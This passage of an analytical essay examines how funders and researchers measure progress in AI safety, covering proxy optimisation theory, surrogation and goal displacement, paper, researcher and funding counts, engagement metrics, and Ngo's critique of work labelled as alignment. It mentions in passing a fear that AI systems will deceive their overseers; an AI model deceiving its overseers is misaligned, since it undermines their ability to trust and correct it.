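| Paying for true value | 1 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The best bonus produces a surplus of 1.8, compared with the 5 the employer could get by paying for true value directly. A bonus above 1.2 is worse than none, because the researcher then works very hard on the wrong things.

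The loss depends on the angle between the vector of weights in the true value, (1, 3), and the vector of weights in the measure, (3, 1). The cosine of that angle is (1 × 3 + 3 × 1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.6. In this model, the best bonus always captures a share of the possible surplus equal to the square of the cosine, so here it captures 36%.

A measure that ignored quick papers and counted only replications would do much better. Its cosine with true value is about 0.95, so the best bonus would yield a surplus of 4.5 out of 5. An incomplete measure can therefore beat a complete one with the wrong weights, at least if the activities don't compete for the researcher's time. If they do, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplest model, leaving one out can be disastrous.

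The model also shows why a measure that correlates strongly with the goal may still be a poor basis for pay. In Gibbons's example, a division's earnings and its parent company's share price both move with the business cycle, but paying the division's managers for earnings can still lead them to neglect the long term. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes measures by their distortion and risk, and applies this framework to organisations including research labs and non-profits. In the earlier example, distortion is the angle between the arrows, and risk would be random noise in the measure.

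No one can calculate the angle for AI safety research, because that would require knowing how much each activity lowers the risk. A funder can still ask which activities a measure would encourage, and whether it would pay for those directly.

### Mistaking the measure for the goal

In all these models, people know the difference between the measure and the goal, and respond sensibly to what their employer pays for. Surrogation, in which people lose sight of the goal and act as though the measure were the goal, needs a different explanation.

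Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) introduced the term in *Lost in Translation* to describe managers who work with a company strategy. The strategy might be to keep customers happy, as measured by a survey score. Choi and colleagues based their predictions on attribute substitution, a psychological theory that people who face a hard question unknowingly answer an easier one. A manager asked whether customers are happy might instead answer whether the score went up.

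Two experiments compared managers paid on one measure of a strategic goal with managers paid on several. Surrogation, or treating the measure as the goal, was more common with a single measure. One possible reason is that several measures sometimes conflict, which reminds people that none of them is the goal. Paying on several measures might therefore help a safety lab even if the added measures are as flawed as the first, although it would make the pay scheme more complicated.

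Involving people in choosing the strategy also seems to reduce surrogation. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found less of it among managers who had selected the strategy themselves. To their surprise, they did not find that deliberating about a strategy reduced surrogation, although deliberation is a large part of selecting one. If this holds for research groups, a director who discusses the group's aims with staff but makes the decision alone may get little benefit.

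A later study, *Surrogation: The Roles of Measurement and Cognitive Effort*, found that the presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, even when their pay did not depend on it. This suggests that a figure can do harm even if nobody uses it to hand out rewards. A chart of safety papers per year, for example, might lead its readers to think of progress as a number of papers. The study also found support for the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart.

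Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024), in *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, used brain imaging to study the mental effort of thinking about measures and strategy. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones were more active when people read phrases about measures than when they read phrases about strategy. Regions that respond more to abstract words showed the opposite pattern. This fits the idea that measures are easier to grasp because they are more concrete. Greater brain activity and slower responses were also associated with less surrogation.

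Black and colleagues take this as evidence that thinking harder can reduce surrogation. That is plausible, but the link is only a correlation, and people who care more about a strategy might both think longer and surrogate less. That claim also fits poorly with the 2013 result about deliberation. Perhaps thinking helps mainly when someone is using the measure, rather than in a discussion beforehand, but these studies don't settle that.

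All this research concerns business strategy, and AI safety researchers could be more or less likely to treat a measure as the goal. They spend years on their subject and often argue about whether their measures are any good, which should protect them. But they rarely get the clear correction that a company gets when it loses money.

### When the means become the end

Organisations can lose sight of their goals even when they use no numerical measure. The sociologist Robert Merton described this in 1940, in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, and called it the displacement of goals. A bureaucracy needs its officials to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules strictly. Over time the officials come to value following the rules for its own sake. They then apply the rules in cases their writers did not foresee, and the discipline that usually makes the organisation efficient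 defeats the organisation's purpose in these cases.

Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian-born pilot on Admiral Byrd's expedition to Antarctica. Balchen applied to become a US citizen, which required five years' continuous residence. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going on the expedition, although the expedition was American.

This differs from Kerr's folly because the officials had nothing obvious to gain from refusing Balchen and had come to follow the rule out of habit. Kerr also uses the term "goal displacement" for a case closer to treating a measure as the goal, in which students pursue grades because employers and graduate schools reward them, and universities end up with plagiarism and essay-writing services. Goal displacement can begin with either a reward or a habit.

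Nearly three decades after Merton, *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals* (Warner and Havens, 1968) connected the problem to how intangible an organisation's goals are. An organisation that builds bridges can see whether it has built one. Members of an organisation that aims to strengthen a community can tell whether they held the meetings and kept the membership up much more easily than whether the community is stronger, and these activities can gradually replace the goal.

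Lowering the risk from advanced AI is a very intangible goal. A safety organisation might start a training programme because the field lacks researchers, judge each year by how many people completed it, and keep expanding it after the main shortage is no longer of researchers. An outsider can look for this kind of goal displacement by asking what evidence would persuade the staff to end the programme. If they can't think of any, the programme has probably become the goal. This is more telling than whether the organisation's activities have changed, since it may have changed them because it learned something, or kept them because they are still the best available.

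### Is it always wrong to adopt a proxy?

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a similar change in individuals in *Value Capture* (2024). People start with rich and subtle values, enter a setting where they find simplified versions of them, usually as numbers, and come to base their decisions on the simplified versions. For example, someone might join a safety lab to prevent a catastrophe and within a few years be choosing projects by how many citations they will attract. Nguyen objects partly because institutions design such numbers to compare many people, so anyone who adopts one as a personal value stops fitting their values to their own life and circumstances.

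In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but thinks it is unclear what. By definition, a proxy leaves out part of what people value, but it can let them make decisions when the whole is too complicated to measure. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

In a model by the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the state of the world consists of several features, and a proxy measures only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. If any resources remain in an unmeasured feature, moving them to a measured one will raise the score. The score is therefore highest when every unmeasured feature is at its minimum.

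Whether that is harmful depends partly on the starting point. In one of Neth's examples, the true value is the sum of two features, x and y. Neither feature can fall below zero, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best outcome is about 3.32 of each, for a value of 6.64. Maximising x alone gives an x of about 4.25 and a y of zero, for a value of about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, worth 6, but a slight gain for someone who started with 2 of each, worth 4.

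Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argued that maximising a proxy eventually does harm under a fairly general condition. Neth finds that condition too weak, because it guarantees harm only if the unmeasured features can fall low enough, and also too strong, because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It holds when some unmeasured feature is currently above its minimum, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. Suppose a department counts papers but not their significance. If its papers currently have some significance, and no number of trivial papers could make up for losing it, maximising the count will eventually leave the department worse off than it is now.

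This seems a reasonable description of AI safety research, where a thousand worthless papers would not replace a few good ones. But Neth's result concerns the long run and doesn't show how soon the harm begins. Maximising the proxy may help for a while, and a funder who gives little weight to paper counts may never reach the point where using them does harm.

Neth considers several remedies. People can replace a proxy when it starts to fail, which is why Neth defends critics of AI who "move the goalposts" when a system passes a test of intelligence without being generally intelligent. They can also use several proxies at once, although all of them may miss the same thing. Or they can pursue one proxy and stop when things get worse, which Neth calls chill optimization. This last remedy requires only a rough sense of whether true value is rising or falling, but even that may be hard to get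 in AI safety because of the attribution problem.

Neth's result supports only part of Nguyen's worry, though Neth presents it as a vindication. The person who began with 2 of each feature was better off after maximising x, but Nguyen could still object that they had stopped caring about y. Someone who has stopped caring about y also can't use Neth's last remedy. A lab director who uses a paper count as a rough guide can drop it when the papers become trivial, but one who believes that papers are progress will see no reason to drop it while the count is rising.

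## Counting papers, researchers and money

AI safety research has grown quickly by every available count. The number of papers, the number of researchers and the amount of funding have each more than doubled within three years. The field therefore has far more resources, but it is harder to tell whether this growth is also evidence of progress, partly because each count depends on what people include.

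### Papers at the main conferences

In 2026 researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. The model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety.

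| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold between 2019 and 2026, even though NeurIPS 2026 had not yet taken place. Some of that rise came from the conferences accepting over four times as many papers, so the share of papers about safety rose less, about 25-fold.

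Interpretability was the largest subject, with 657 papers. Together with alignment training, adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them) and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws), it made up 73 per cent of the total. Agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed agents reason and decide, had 27 papers. AI control, the study of how to prevent harm even from a misaligned model, had nine.

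More people may work on control than the nine papers suggest, because the count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Funding also suggests more activity. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that its grant-makers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a lab that pioneered control. The team that counted the papers recommends treating the results as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research.

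The team also searched the papers for links to a list of safety organisations and funders. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text the team could retrieve. The number of papers without a link rose from four to 804. Perhaps mainstream researchers have become convinced that safety matters, as many people in the field hoped. Or perhaps some of them now describe work they would have done anyway as safety research. The count cannot distinguish these explanations, because the language model was given only the authors' descriptions of their work.

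### Papers that may not matter

The model scored how central safety was to each safety paper on a seven-point scale. The team also wanted to score relevance to catastrophic risk, but found that language models judged this poorly and that human judgements could contradict each other. A paper on a narrow attack against an obsolete model could be entirely about safety but have almost no relevance to catastrophic risk.

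This is a serious gap, because relevance connects a paper to the goal of lowering the risk. Better language models might not close it, because two careful readers could rate the same paper's relevance very differently if one mainly fears that AI systems will deceive their overseers and the other mainly fears that criminals will misuse them.

The growth is so large, however, that some of it is probably relevant work. Even if all nine safety papers from 2019 were relevant to catastrophic risk and only one in 50 of those from 2026 was, there would still have been about 20 relevant papers in 2026, more than twice as many as in 2019. The count is decent evidence that relevant work at these conferences has increased, but it gives little idea of how much there is.

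*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* gives a gloomier view. Its author, a former quantitative trader, started with about 350 papers, collected about 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude read and summarise those it confidently classed as safety, which produced a database of close to 4,000 papers. The author judged that most were not substantive, and blamed academic careers that reward novelty and citations. This judgement deserves limited weight because the author is new to the field and states no test of what makes a paper substantive.

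Paper counts may also become harder to interpret as AI makes papers easier to write. *An analysis of AI-generated content* looked for AI-written text in submissions to an interpretability workshop. It found more in papers with a single author and in papers by people who were first author on several. The detector recognises only writing style, so its results don't show who did the research, and an AI-written paper may still be good. But a given number of papers no longer represents as much human work as it did in 2019.

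### How the boundary changes the trend

The definition of AI safety can change the trend in paper counts as well as the total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI, uses keywords to count papers on "responsible AI", which includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. These papers made up about 8 per cent of the total at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2025, a share that has been flat since 2019. Over the same period, the narrower category of safety rose from 0.3 to 6.1 per cent.

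Both trends could be accurate if researchers moved into safety from subjects such as fairness. But the methods also differ. In 2025 Stanford HAI counted 641 papers on security and safety at six conferences, while the language model classified 744 papers as safety at just three of them. Interpretability may explain part of the mismatch. Stanford HAI has a separate category for transparency and explainability, and the language model had to count interpretability as safety but not explainability. If researchers now write "interpretable" in abstracts where they used to write "explainable", their papers could move into the safety class without any change in the research. The team acknowledges that this boundary is fuzzy and has published the model's reasoning for every paper so that others can check it.

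ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks research on emerging technology, uses another broad definition. Its definition, set out in *How we define AI safety*, covers research on making AI systems do their intended jobs with minimal side effects in real-world conditions. This includes bias and explainability but excludes most work on privacy. ETO warns that no objective definition exists, so its figures are estimates. Using this definition, *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Annual output grew by 312 per cent, but safety still made up only about 2 per cent of AI research.

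People can cite the 25-fold rise to argue that AI safety is booming or the 2 per cent to argue that it is neglected, and neither figure is wrong. Anyone who uses a paper count to argue about the field's direction should check whether the conclusion holds under a different definition.

### Researchers

Stephen McAleese has twice estimated the number of people in the field, in full-time equivalents, which count two half-time researchers as one. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* put the number at about 400 in 2022, including 300 in technical work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put it at about 1,100, including 600 in technical work. No comparable figure for 2026 seems to exist, but the number could be much higher. One forecast from the spring was that research fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year, though not all of them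 will find jobs in the field.

For the 2025 estimate, McAleese listed organisations that work on AI safety, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made "an intuitive guess" about each. The estimate misses university researchers who study safety without belonging to a safety organisation. McAleese suspected in *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* that this group had grown faster than the number of people in the newer organisations. The estimate also misses company staff who work on safety only some of the time. Readers said the list left out many Chinese groups, which could be a large omission. Researchers at Chinese institutions contributed to 12 per cent of safety articles from 2019 to 2024, according to ETO's *AI safety*, which uses a broad definition.

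Other entries were too high. McAleese put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, at about four people in 2022 and 25 in 2025. A member of its staff said that perhaps a quarter of the 25, or about six, did work relevant to the governance of transformative AI. Most of the centre's apparent growth may therefore have come from counting it differently. This also matters for the total, because non-technical staff grew from 100 to 500, which was more than half of the field's growth.

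The growth rate also depends on the 2025 model's assumption that every organisation has been its present size since it was founded, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in every year from 2010. This inflates the early figures and makes growth look slower. The model gives 21 per cent a year for technical staff, whereas growth from 300 to 600 in three years implies about 26 per cent.

One reader noticed that McAleese had revised the figures for past years upwards, and suggested that the 2025 figure might be 50 to 100 per cent too low for the same reason. McAleese replied that the new model and a longer list of organisations could explain the revisions. The field has grown in every version of the figures, but the exact growth rate is unreliable.

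### Money

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant platform Manifund last updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders. Their entries add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. These totals are rough, because funders sometimes give to each other and many entries are guesses. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of the 2026 figure but had not yet published a list of its grants for AI resilience, the programme that includes its safety work. Without that entry, expected giving for 2026 would still be nearly three times the 2025 total. The table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own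 safety teams.

Coefficient Giving calls its dollar figures "a proxy" for how many exciting opportunities it finds and how quickly it approves them, and says that moving money is not the goal. But its spending could rise without any increase in good opportunities, because it has also changed how it gives. It now encourages grantees to consider larger computing budgets and higher salaries, and higher salaries make the same research cost more. A typical grant also now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator.

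### Are inputs evidence of progress?

The case for counting is that research needs people and money. If the field had still been publishing nine conference papers a year in 2026, it could not have solved much, even allowing for work published elsewhere, and funders would have had good reason to think the research was failing. A large count removes that particular reason for pessimism.

A large number of papers, researchers or dollars is much weaker evidence of success than a tiny number is of failure. All three could have grown just as fast if the research had done nothing to lower the risk, because AI became far more prominent over the same period. Growing danger can even attract more money and researchers. Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster partly because rapid progress in capabilities suggests that transformative AI may arrive soon. A rise in funding may therefore show that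 donors are more worried, possibly with good reason.

It is also unclear how much research a bigger field produces. McAleese's 2022 analysis used Lotka's law, a rule about how unevenly researchers publish:

Y = C / Xⁿ

Here Y is the number of people who publish X pieces, C is the number who publish one, and n controls how quickly Y falls as X rises. On the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, n was about 2.3. If 80 people post once, about 16 post twice and six post three times. Doubling C doubles all of these numbers and total output, but only because the formula assumes that newcomers are as productive as the people already there.

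One reader pointed instead to Price's law, which holds that half the work comes from a number of researchers equal to the square root of the total. That would be 20 people in a field of 400 and about 33 in a field of 1,100, so the most productive group would have grown much more slowly than the field.

Neither law shows whether the output is useful. McAleese cautioned that more posts don't necessarily mean faster progress, and that extra researchers help most when a problem splits into parts that people can work on separately. In reply to a reader, McAleese gave historical comparisons produced with ChatGPT: the Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people and the Human Genome Project about 3,000 researchers, whereas Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone. Nobody can say whether 1,100 people are enough without knowing which of these efforts AI safety resembles.

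Counts are more useful for deciding where to add people. McAleese's original reason for counting was that an extra researcher is worth more in a neglected field, so a low count is a reason to join it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) found that safety teams made up less than 5 per cent of staff at each of the five large AI companies it compared. Funders can also use counts to find neglected subjects, provided they first check for existing work that the counts miss. Arb Research acknowledges that its review mostly captures problems people can already write papers about.

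The size of safety research relative to capabilities research may matter more than its size alone for judging whether it is keeping up. A reader of McAleese's 2025 estimate thought that the number of capabilities researchers was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year. If so, and if the number of technical safety staff is growing by 21 per cent a year, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is falling by roughly a tenth every year.

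## Affiliation and reputation as evidence of progress

Someone who distrusts paper counts may look at who wrote the papers instead. Readers usually judge a proposal more favourably if it comes from a well-known safety lab than if it comes from a stranger. In 1979 the management scholar William Ouchi explained why organisations come to rely on this kind of evidence.

Ouchi's *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* classifies jobs by whether managers can measure the results and whether they know which steps produce good ones. Managers of a clothes shop may not know what makes a good salesperson, but they can count sales. In a tin-can factory, managers may struggle to measure each worker's contribution, but they know how to run the machines and can watch whether workers run them properly.

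A research laboratory often can't manage its people by rules or by results, because nobody can write rules that reliably lead to a breakthrough and it may take decades to find out which results mattered. Ouchi expected such a laboratory to choose its people carefully, teach them its values and reward those who display them. He called this clan control.

AI safety research resembles the laboratory Ouchi describes, because nobody can observe how much the research lowers the risk from AI, and there is no agreed procedure for making advanced AI safe. Ouchi's theory therefore predicts that people in the field will judge one another by training, employer and apparent commitment. But Ouchi was writing about control within an organisation, where colleagues see each other's work every day and may notice when someone hides a failed experiment. A funder who sees only the laboratory's name on a CV has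 to trust the applicant's colleagues to notice such problems.

### When membership is informative

Membership of a group is useful evidence for a funder if people who do useful work are much more likely than others to get in and stay in. Suppose 20 per cent of the applicants to a safety lab would do useful research, and the lab's work trial accepts 80 per cent of them and 10 per cent of everyone else. For every 1,000 applicants, the lab takes 160 people who would do useful research and 80 who would not, so each member has a two in three chance of doing useful research. If the trial were easier and accepted 40 per cent of the others, the chance would fall to one in three.

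Membership can become weaker evidence even if the trial stays as hard. A lab that becomes famous and pays well will attract people who mainly want fame and money. If only 5 per cent of applicants would now do useful research, the original trial would accept 40 useful researchers and 95 other people from every 1,000 applicants, so about 30 per cent of those accepted would be useful.

Good colleagues can make up for a weak test of a researcher's work if they can recognise useless work and are willing to say so. Membership of a group is almost no evidence of progress when joining takes only enthusiasm, or when members judge newcomers mainly by whether other members like them.

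### Counting highly engaged people

AI safety has drawn many of its researchers and much of its money from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the movement's largest conferences and supports its university groups. In 2021 the Centre's main aim was to increase the number of "highly engaged" effective altruists.

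The Centre defined these as people who were motivated partly by impartial care for others, thought very carefully about how best to help, and were taking significant action, most likely through their careers. It set a high bar for each criterion. Staff either interviewed a person or looked for other strong evidence, such as a job at an organisation with high standards and close ties to the movement.

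Such a job is reasonable evidence if the employer tested the person thoroughly. But an employer with close ties to the movement may have hired the person partly because they seemed engaged, in which case the Centre counted the same impression twice.

The Centre aimed to grow by roughly 40 per cent a year and was wary of going much faster. It thought something like an apprenticeship was the best way for newcomers to learn some of the movement's habits, such as questioning their own beliefs. If that took a couple of years, it would limit how quickly new people could train others. This is close to clan control, which depends on members having time to absorb the group's values.

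In 2022 a student who had been put off by a university group before joining the movement argued that counting highly engaged people was driving away some of those the movement most needed. The student imagined two newcomers at an introductory course. Alice disputes some of the assumptions, and the organisers thank her but ignore her objections. Bob has been looking for a purpose and finds the arguments thrilling. An organiser who wants ten more highly engaged members by the end of the year will spend time with Bob, although Alice may be better at working out what matters most.

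An organiser might never discover this mistake, because people who leave after one meeting rarely explain why. The mistake could also spread, since recruits like Bob may become organisers and recruit people like themselves. The student pointed out that if the movement doubled every year, half its members at any time would have joined within the past year.

The student's evidence was personal experience and a few friends' stories, so it doesn't show how often this happened. The student also conceded that in AI safety, one person who works on the problem may be worth more than a hundred machine-learning researchers who merely think it sounds important. Counting only fully committed members seemed less suitable for government, where a hundred sympathetic officials might achieve more than one such member.

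In *Description of primary metric*, Schmidt criticised the count of highly engaged people for similar reasons while designing a different measure for Impact Academy, which ran a fellowship for people who wanted to do good with their careers. The count recorded only whether a person was highly engaged, although some people have far more impact than others. Schmidt also thought it put too much weight on taking part in the community instead of doing good.

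The Centre now tracks several levels of engagement:

| Level | 2024 | 2025 | Examples of what counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 47,000 | 58,000 | Viewing at least three pages of the movement's main website |
| Engaging repeatedly | 8,000 | 10,000 | Finishing an online course |
| Starting to act | 3,900 | 4,900 | Attending EA Global, the main conference |
| Contributing | About 2,250 | About 2,700 | Taking a recognisably high-impact job after using the Centre's programmes |

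All four levels grew by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025, against targets of 7.5 to 10 per cent for the Centre's programmes. The last figure for 2025 is partly extrapolated, because the Centre lost access to some of its data in November.

Counting people by level is better than a single yes-or-no count because it separates curiosity from action, but the measure still depends largely on affiliation. The Centre acknowledges that attending EA Global does not alone show commitment, and counts it because the conference's admission bar is similar to what the Centre is looking for. Attendance is therefore only as informative as the admissions process. The highest level leaves out donations and jobs whose value is harder to recognise, and does not assess the quality of anyone's work.

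The Centre has taken some precautions against chasing these numbers. It decided not to promote its job board in 2025 because it doubted that the service was ready, even though promoting it would have helped the Centre reach its targets. It has also hired someone to build up its evaluation work, and that person has prioritised measuring career changes and donations.

### Scoring a change of career

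80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, tried to measure something closer to impact. For several years it counted "impact-adjusted significant plan changes". Staff looked for people who had changed their career plans because of its advice, then scored each change (0.1, 1 or 10, for example) by how much extra good they expected it to do. Ten changes scored at 1 could therefore count as much as one scored at 10.

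Schmidt based Impact Academy's measure partly on this score. At the start of the programme, staff rate each fellow's expected contribution as 0, 1, 2, 10, 20, 100 or 1,000, or below zero if they think the fellow's career would be harmful. Someone rated 10 might have a junior job in a promising field, while someone rated 1,000 is among the best in the world and has pioneered an important cause. Staff rate the fellow again at the end, subtract the first score from the second, and multiply the difference by the share of the change they think the programme caused.

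For example, a fellow might go from 2 to 10 after applying for junior jobs in a promising field. If staff think the programme caused 10 per cent of the change, the programme's score is (10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8.

The large steps reflect a belief that a few careers matter far more than the rest, which may well be true, but they also let one uncertain judgement decide the result. Suppose 39 fellows each add 0.8 points to the programme's score, for a total of 31.2, and another fellow goes from 10 to 100. Nobody can check how much of that last change is due to the programme. If staff credit the programme with half of it, that fellow adds 45 points, more than the other 39 combined. If they credit it with a tenth, that fellow adds only 9.

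The ratings also rely heavily on affiliation and reputation. Staff consider a fellow's jobs, internships and posts on the movement's forum, what they have heard about the fellow, and the fellow's "general impressiveness". Schmidt calls the measure a best guess and warns against optimising for it.

80,000 Hours had similar problems with its score. Its points had no natural meaning, and the largest career changes could matter so much that a rising total was weak evidence that the advice was getting better. Around 2019 it switched to estimating the years of valuable work that its advice had produced, adjusted for quality and timing. A year of work is easier to picture than a point, but someone still has to judge how valuable the year is and who deserves credit for it.

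Delays made the yearly totals harder to use. According to Schmidt, 80,000 Hours found in 2019 that the median time between someone first using its services and being recorded as having changed plans was two years. The totals could therefore have stayed high for some time after a service got worse.

### Placements and publications

Research training programmes usually report what their graduates did next. MATS, one of the best known in AI safety, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for several months. In 2025 it reported that about 80 per cent of its earlier alumni were working in AI safety and about 10 per cent had helped found an organisation or research team. Its fellows had contributed to well over 100 publications.

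Someone has usually judged the person or the work behind these figures, though not always the part that matters:

| Figure | Who has judged something | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Job in AI safety | An employer | Whether the person would do the job well |
| New organisation | Usually a funder | Whether the plan and the founders deserved money |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Reviewers | Whether the research was sound and new enough to publish |
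| Preprint or blog post | Possibly a mentor | It varies, and sometimes nobody checks it |
| Citation | Another researcher | Whether the work was worth mentioning |

An employer's hiring decision is probably the best evidence here of whether a graduate can do research, particularly if the employer set a work trial. Acceptance at a good conference is useful evidence that the research is competent. But neither employers nor reviewers have to consider whether the work will lower the risk from advanced AI. An employer may need someone to make a product more reliable, and a reviewer may like a clever experiment on a problem that hardly matters.

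The placement rate also doesn't show how much difference the programme made. MATS is selective, and many of the people it accepts might have found jobs in the field anyway. If 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety, but so do 60 per cent of equally promising people who didn't attend, the programme raised the rate by only 20 percentage points.

A reader of one of the Centre for Effective Altruism's updates suggested filling some of a programme's places at random to measure its effect on participants. A programme with 500 applicants and 250 places, for example, could accept the best 150, then draw the other 100 at random from the next 200. It could later compare the 100 who were drawn with the 100 who were not. The draw would barely lower the quality of the intake if staff can hardly tell those 200 apart. The comparison would measure the programme's effect on careers or publications but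 not on risk, and only for applicants near the cutoff.

### What the label "alignment research" covered

People who use job placement figures to measure progress assume that somebody with a job in AI safety is making AI safer. Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, challenged this assumption in August 2026 in *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026). He argues that researchers at the three leading AI companies did a great deal to advance capabilities while describing their work as alignment research.

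Many people in the field had hoped to advance alignment faster than capabilities. Nobody could check whether a particular project did so, and according to Ngo this made it easy for researchers to justify whatever they already wanted to do. For example, a researcher could say that somebody else would have built a system anyway, or that faster progress now would prevent a more dangerous jump later.

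At OpenAI, Paul Christiano and others trained models with human feedback, which they saw as a first step towards supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Ngo thinks the engineering differed little from what a far-sighted capabilities researcher would have done. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, led work on larger language models, partly on the grounds that alignment researchers needed more capable models to study. Ngo reports that Christiano did not support scaling up GPT-2, an early language model.

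OpenAI built WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo recalls one of its leaders presenting it as an alignment project, because a model that can look things up might be more honest, and several researchers motivated by alignment joined the team. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. A researcher from around that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's success brought many billions of dollars into AI.

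DeepMind followed a similar path after Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI and helped persuade it to take large language models seriously. Irving helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. The Sparrow paper presented the work as improving alignment, and Ngo argues that Sparrow was important for Google's later Gemini models.

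Anthropic's first paper described a general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Ngo objects that the company was building an assistant so that it would have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer. The paper argued that language models had become capable enough for researchers to study alignment directly, and that anyone who could do so needed a good excuse not to. That is a sensible reason to study assistants, but it also gave a company that wanted to sell one a reason to call the work alignment.

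Ngo later described how the label could spread from one kind of work to another. Some research tackles the hardest parts of alignment directly. Work on human feedback was supposed to help with that research, and building larger models was supposed to help with human feedback. At each step people treated the supporting work as a typical example of alignment, until someone scaling up models could look like a central figure in the field. This is a form of goal displacement, and a funder who relied on the label would have missed it. (A similar kind of safetywashing can happen through test scores.)

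### Sacrifice as evidence of trustworthiness

Ngo also argues that people in the field mistook altruism for integrity. They took large donations, or sacrifices such as giving up meat, as signs that a person could be trusted with power. Ngo's example is Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent donor to effective altruist causes who was convicted of fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed.

Personal sacrifice is not always good evidence of honesty. Someone who has been vegan for ten years probably cares about animals, but their veganism is weak evidence that they would admit their own project was speeding up dangerous research. Ngo thinks that criticising powerful people when few others do is much stronger evidence of integrity. But judging people by such criticism still favours those who are already prominent, and Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, replied that people get almost no credit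 for harmful steps they choose not to take.

Ngo had to retract one accusation from the essay, which warns about weak evidence of character. It originally said that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which describes how language models improve with more computing power and data. Readers replied that the paper had been held back for about six months and that, according to a well-placed source, Amodei had opposed publishing it. Ngo explained that the claim was an inference from Amodei's position as team leader and senior author. This sort of mistake is easy to make when judging people by their affiliations.

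The essay's account of which projects led to which products is stronger than its account of motives. Ngo worked at two of the companies and cites published papers and books, but can't know what most colleagues believed. One commenter who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team agreed with much of the history but did not recognise the reasoning. The commenter had stayed off WebGPT and had argued at the time that the case for it as an alignment project was obviously weak. People with the same employer and much the same label could hold opposite views of the work.

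### The defence of human feedback

Christiano had defended the work on human feedback more than three years earlier, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). The main argument is that researchers should try a simple solution before a complicated one. Human feedback was the obvious way to make a model do what people want. It also shares many parts with more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Building the simple version also lets researchers see how it fails.

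Christiano thought work on human feedback had sped up capabilities only slightly, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted human feedback sooner or later. Christiano's "wild" guess was that their own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and that human feedback was largely responsible for its success. Christiano at first found the figure implausible, but Habryka was using a broad definition of AI investment. Under that definition, the total was between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of only 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have had an effect of this size, and guessed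 that not releasing it would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks.

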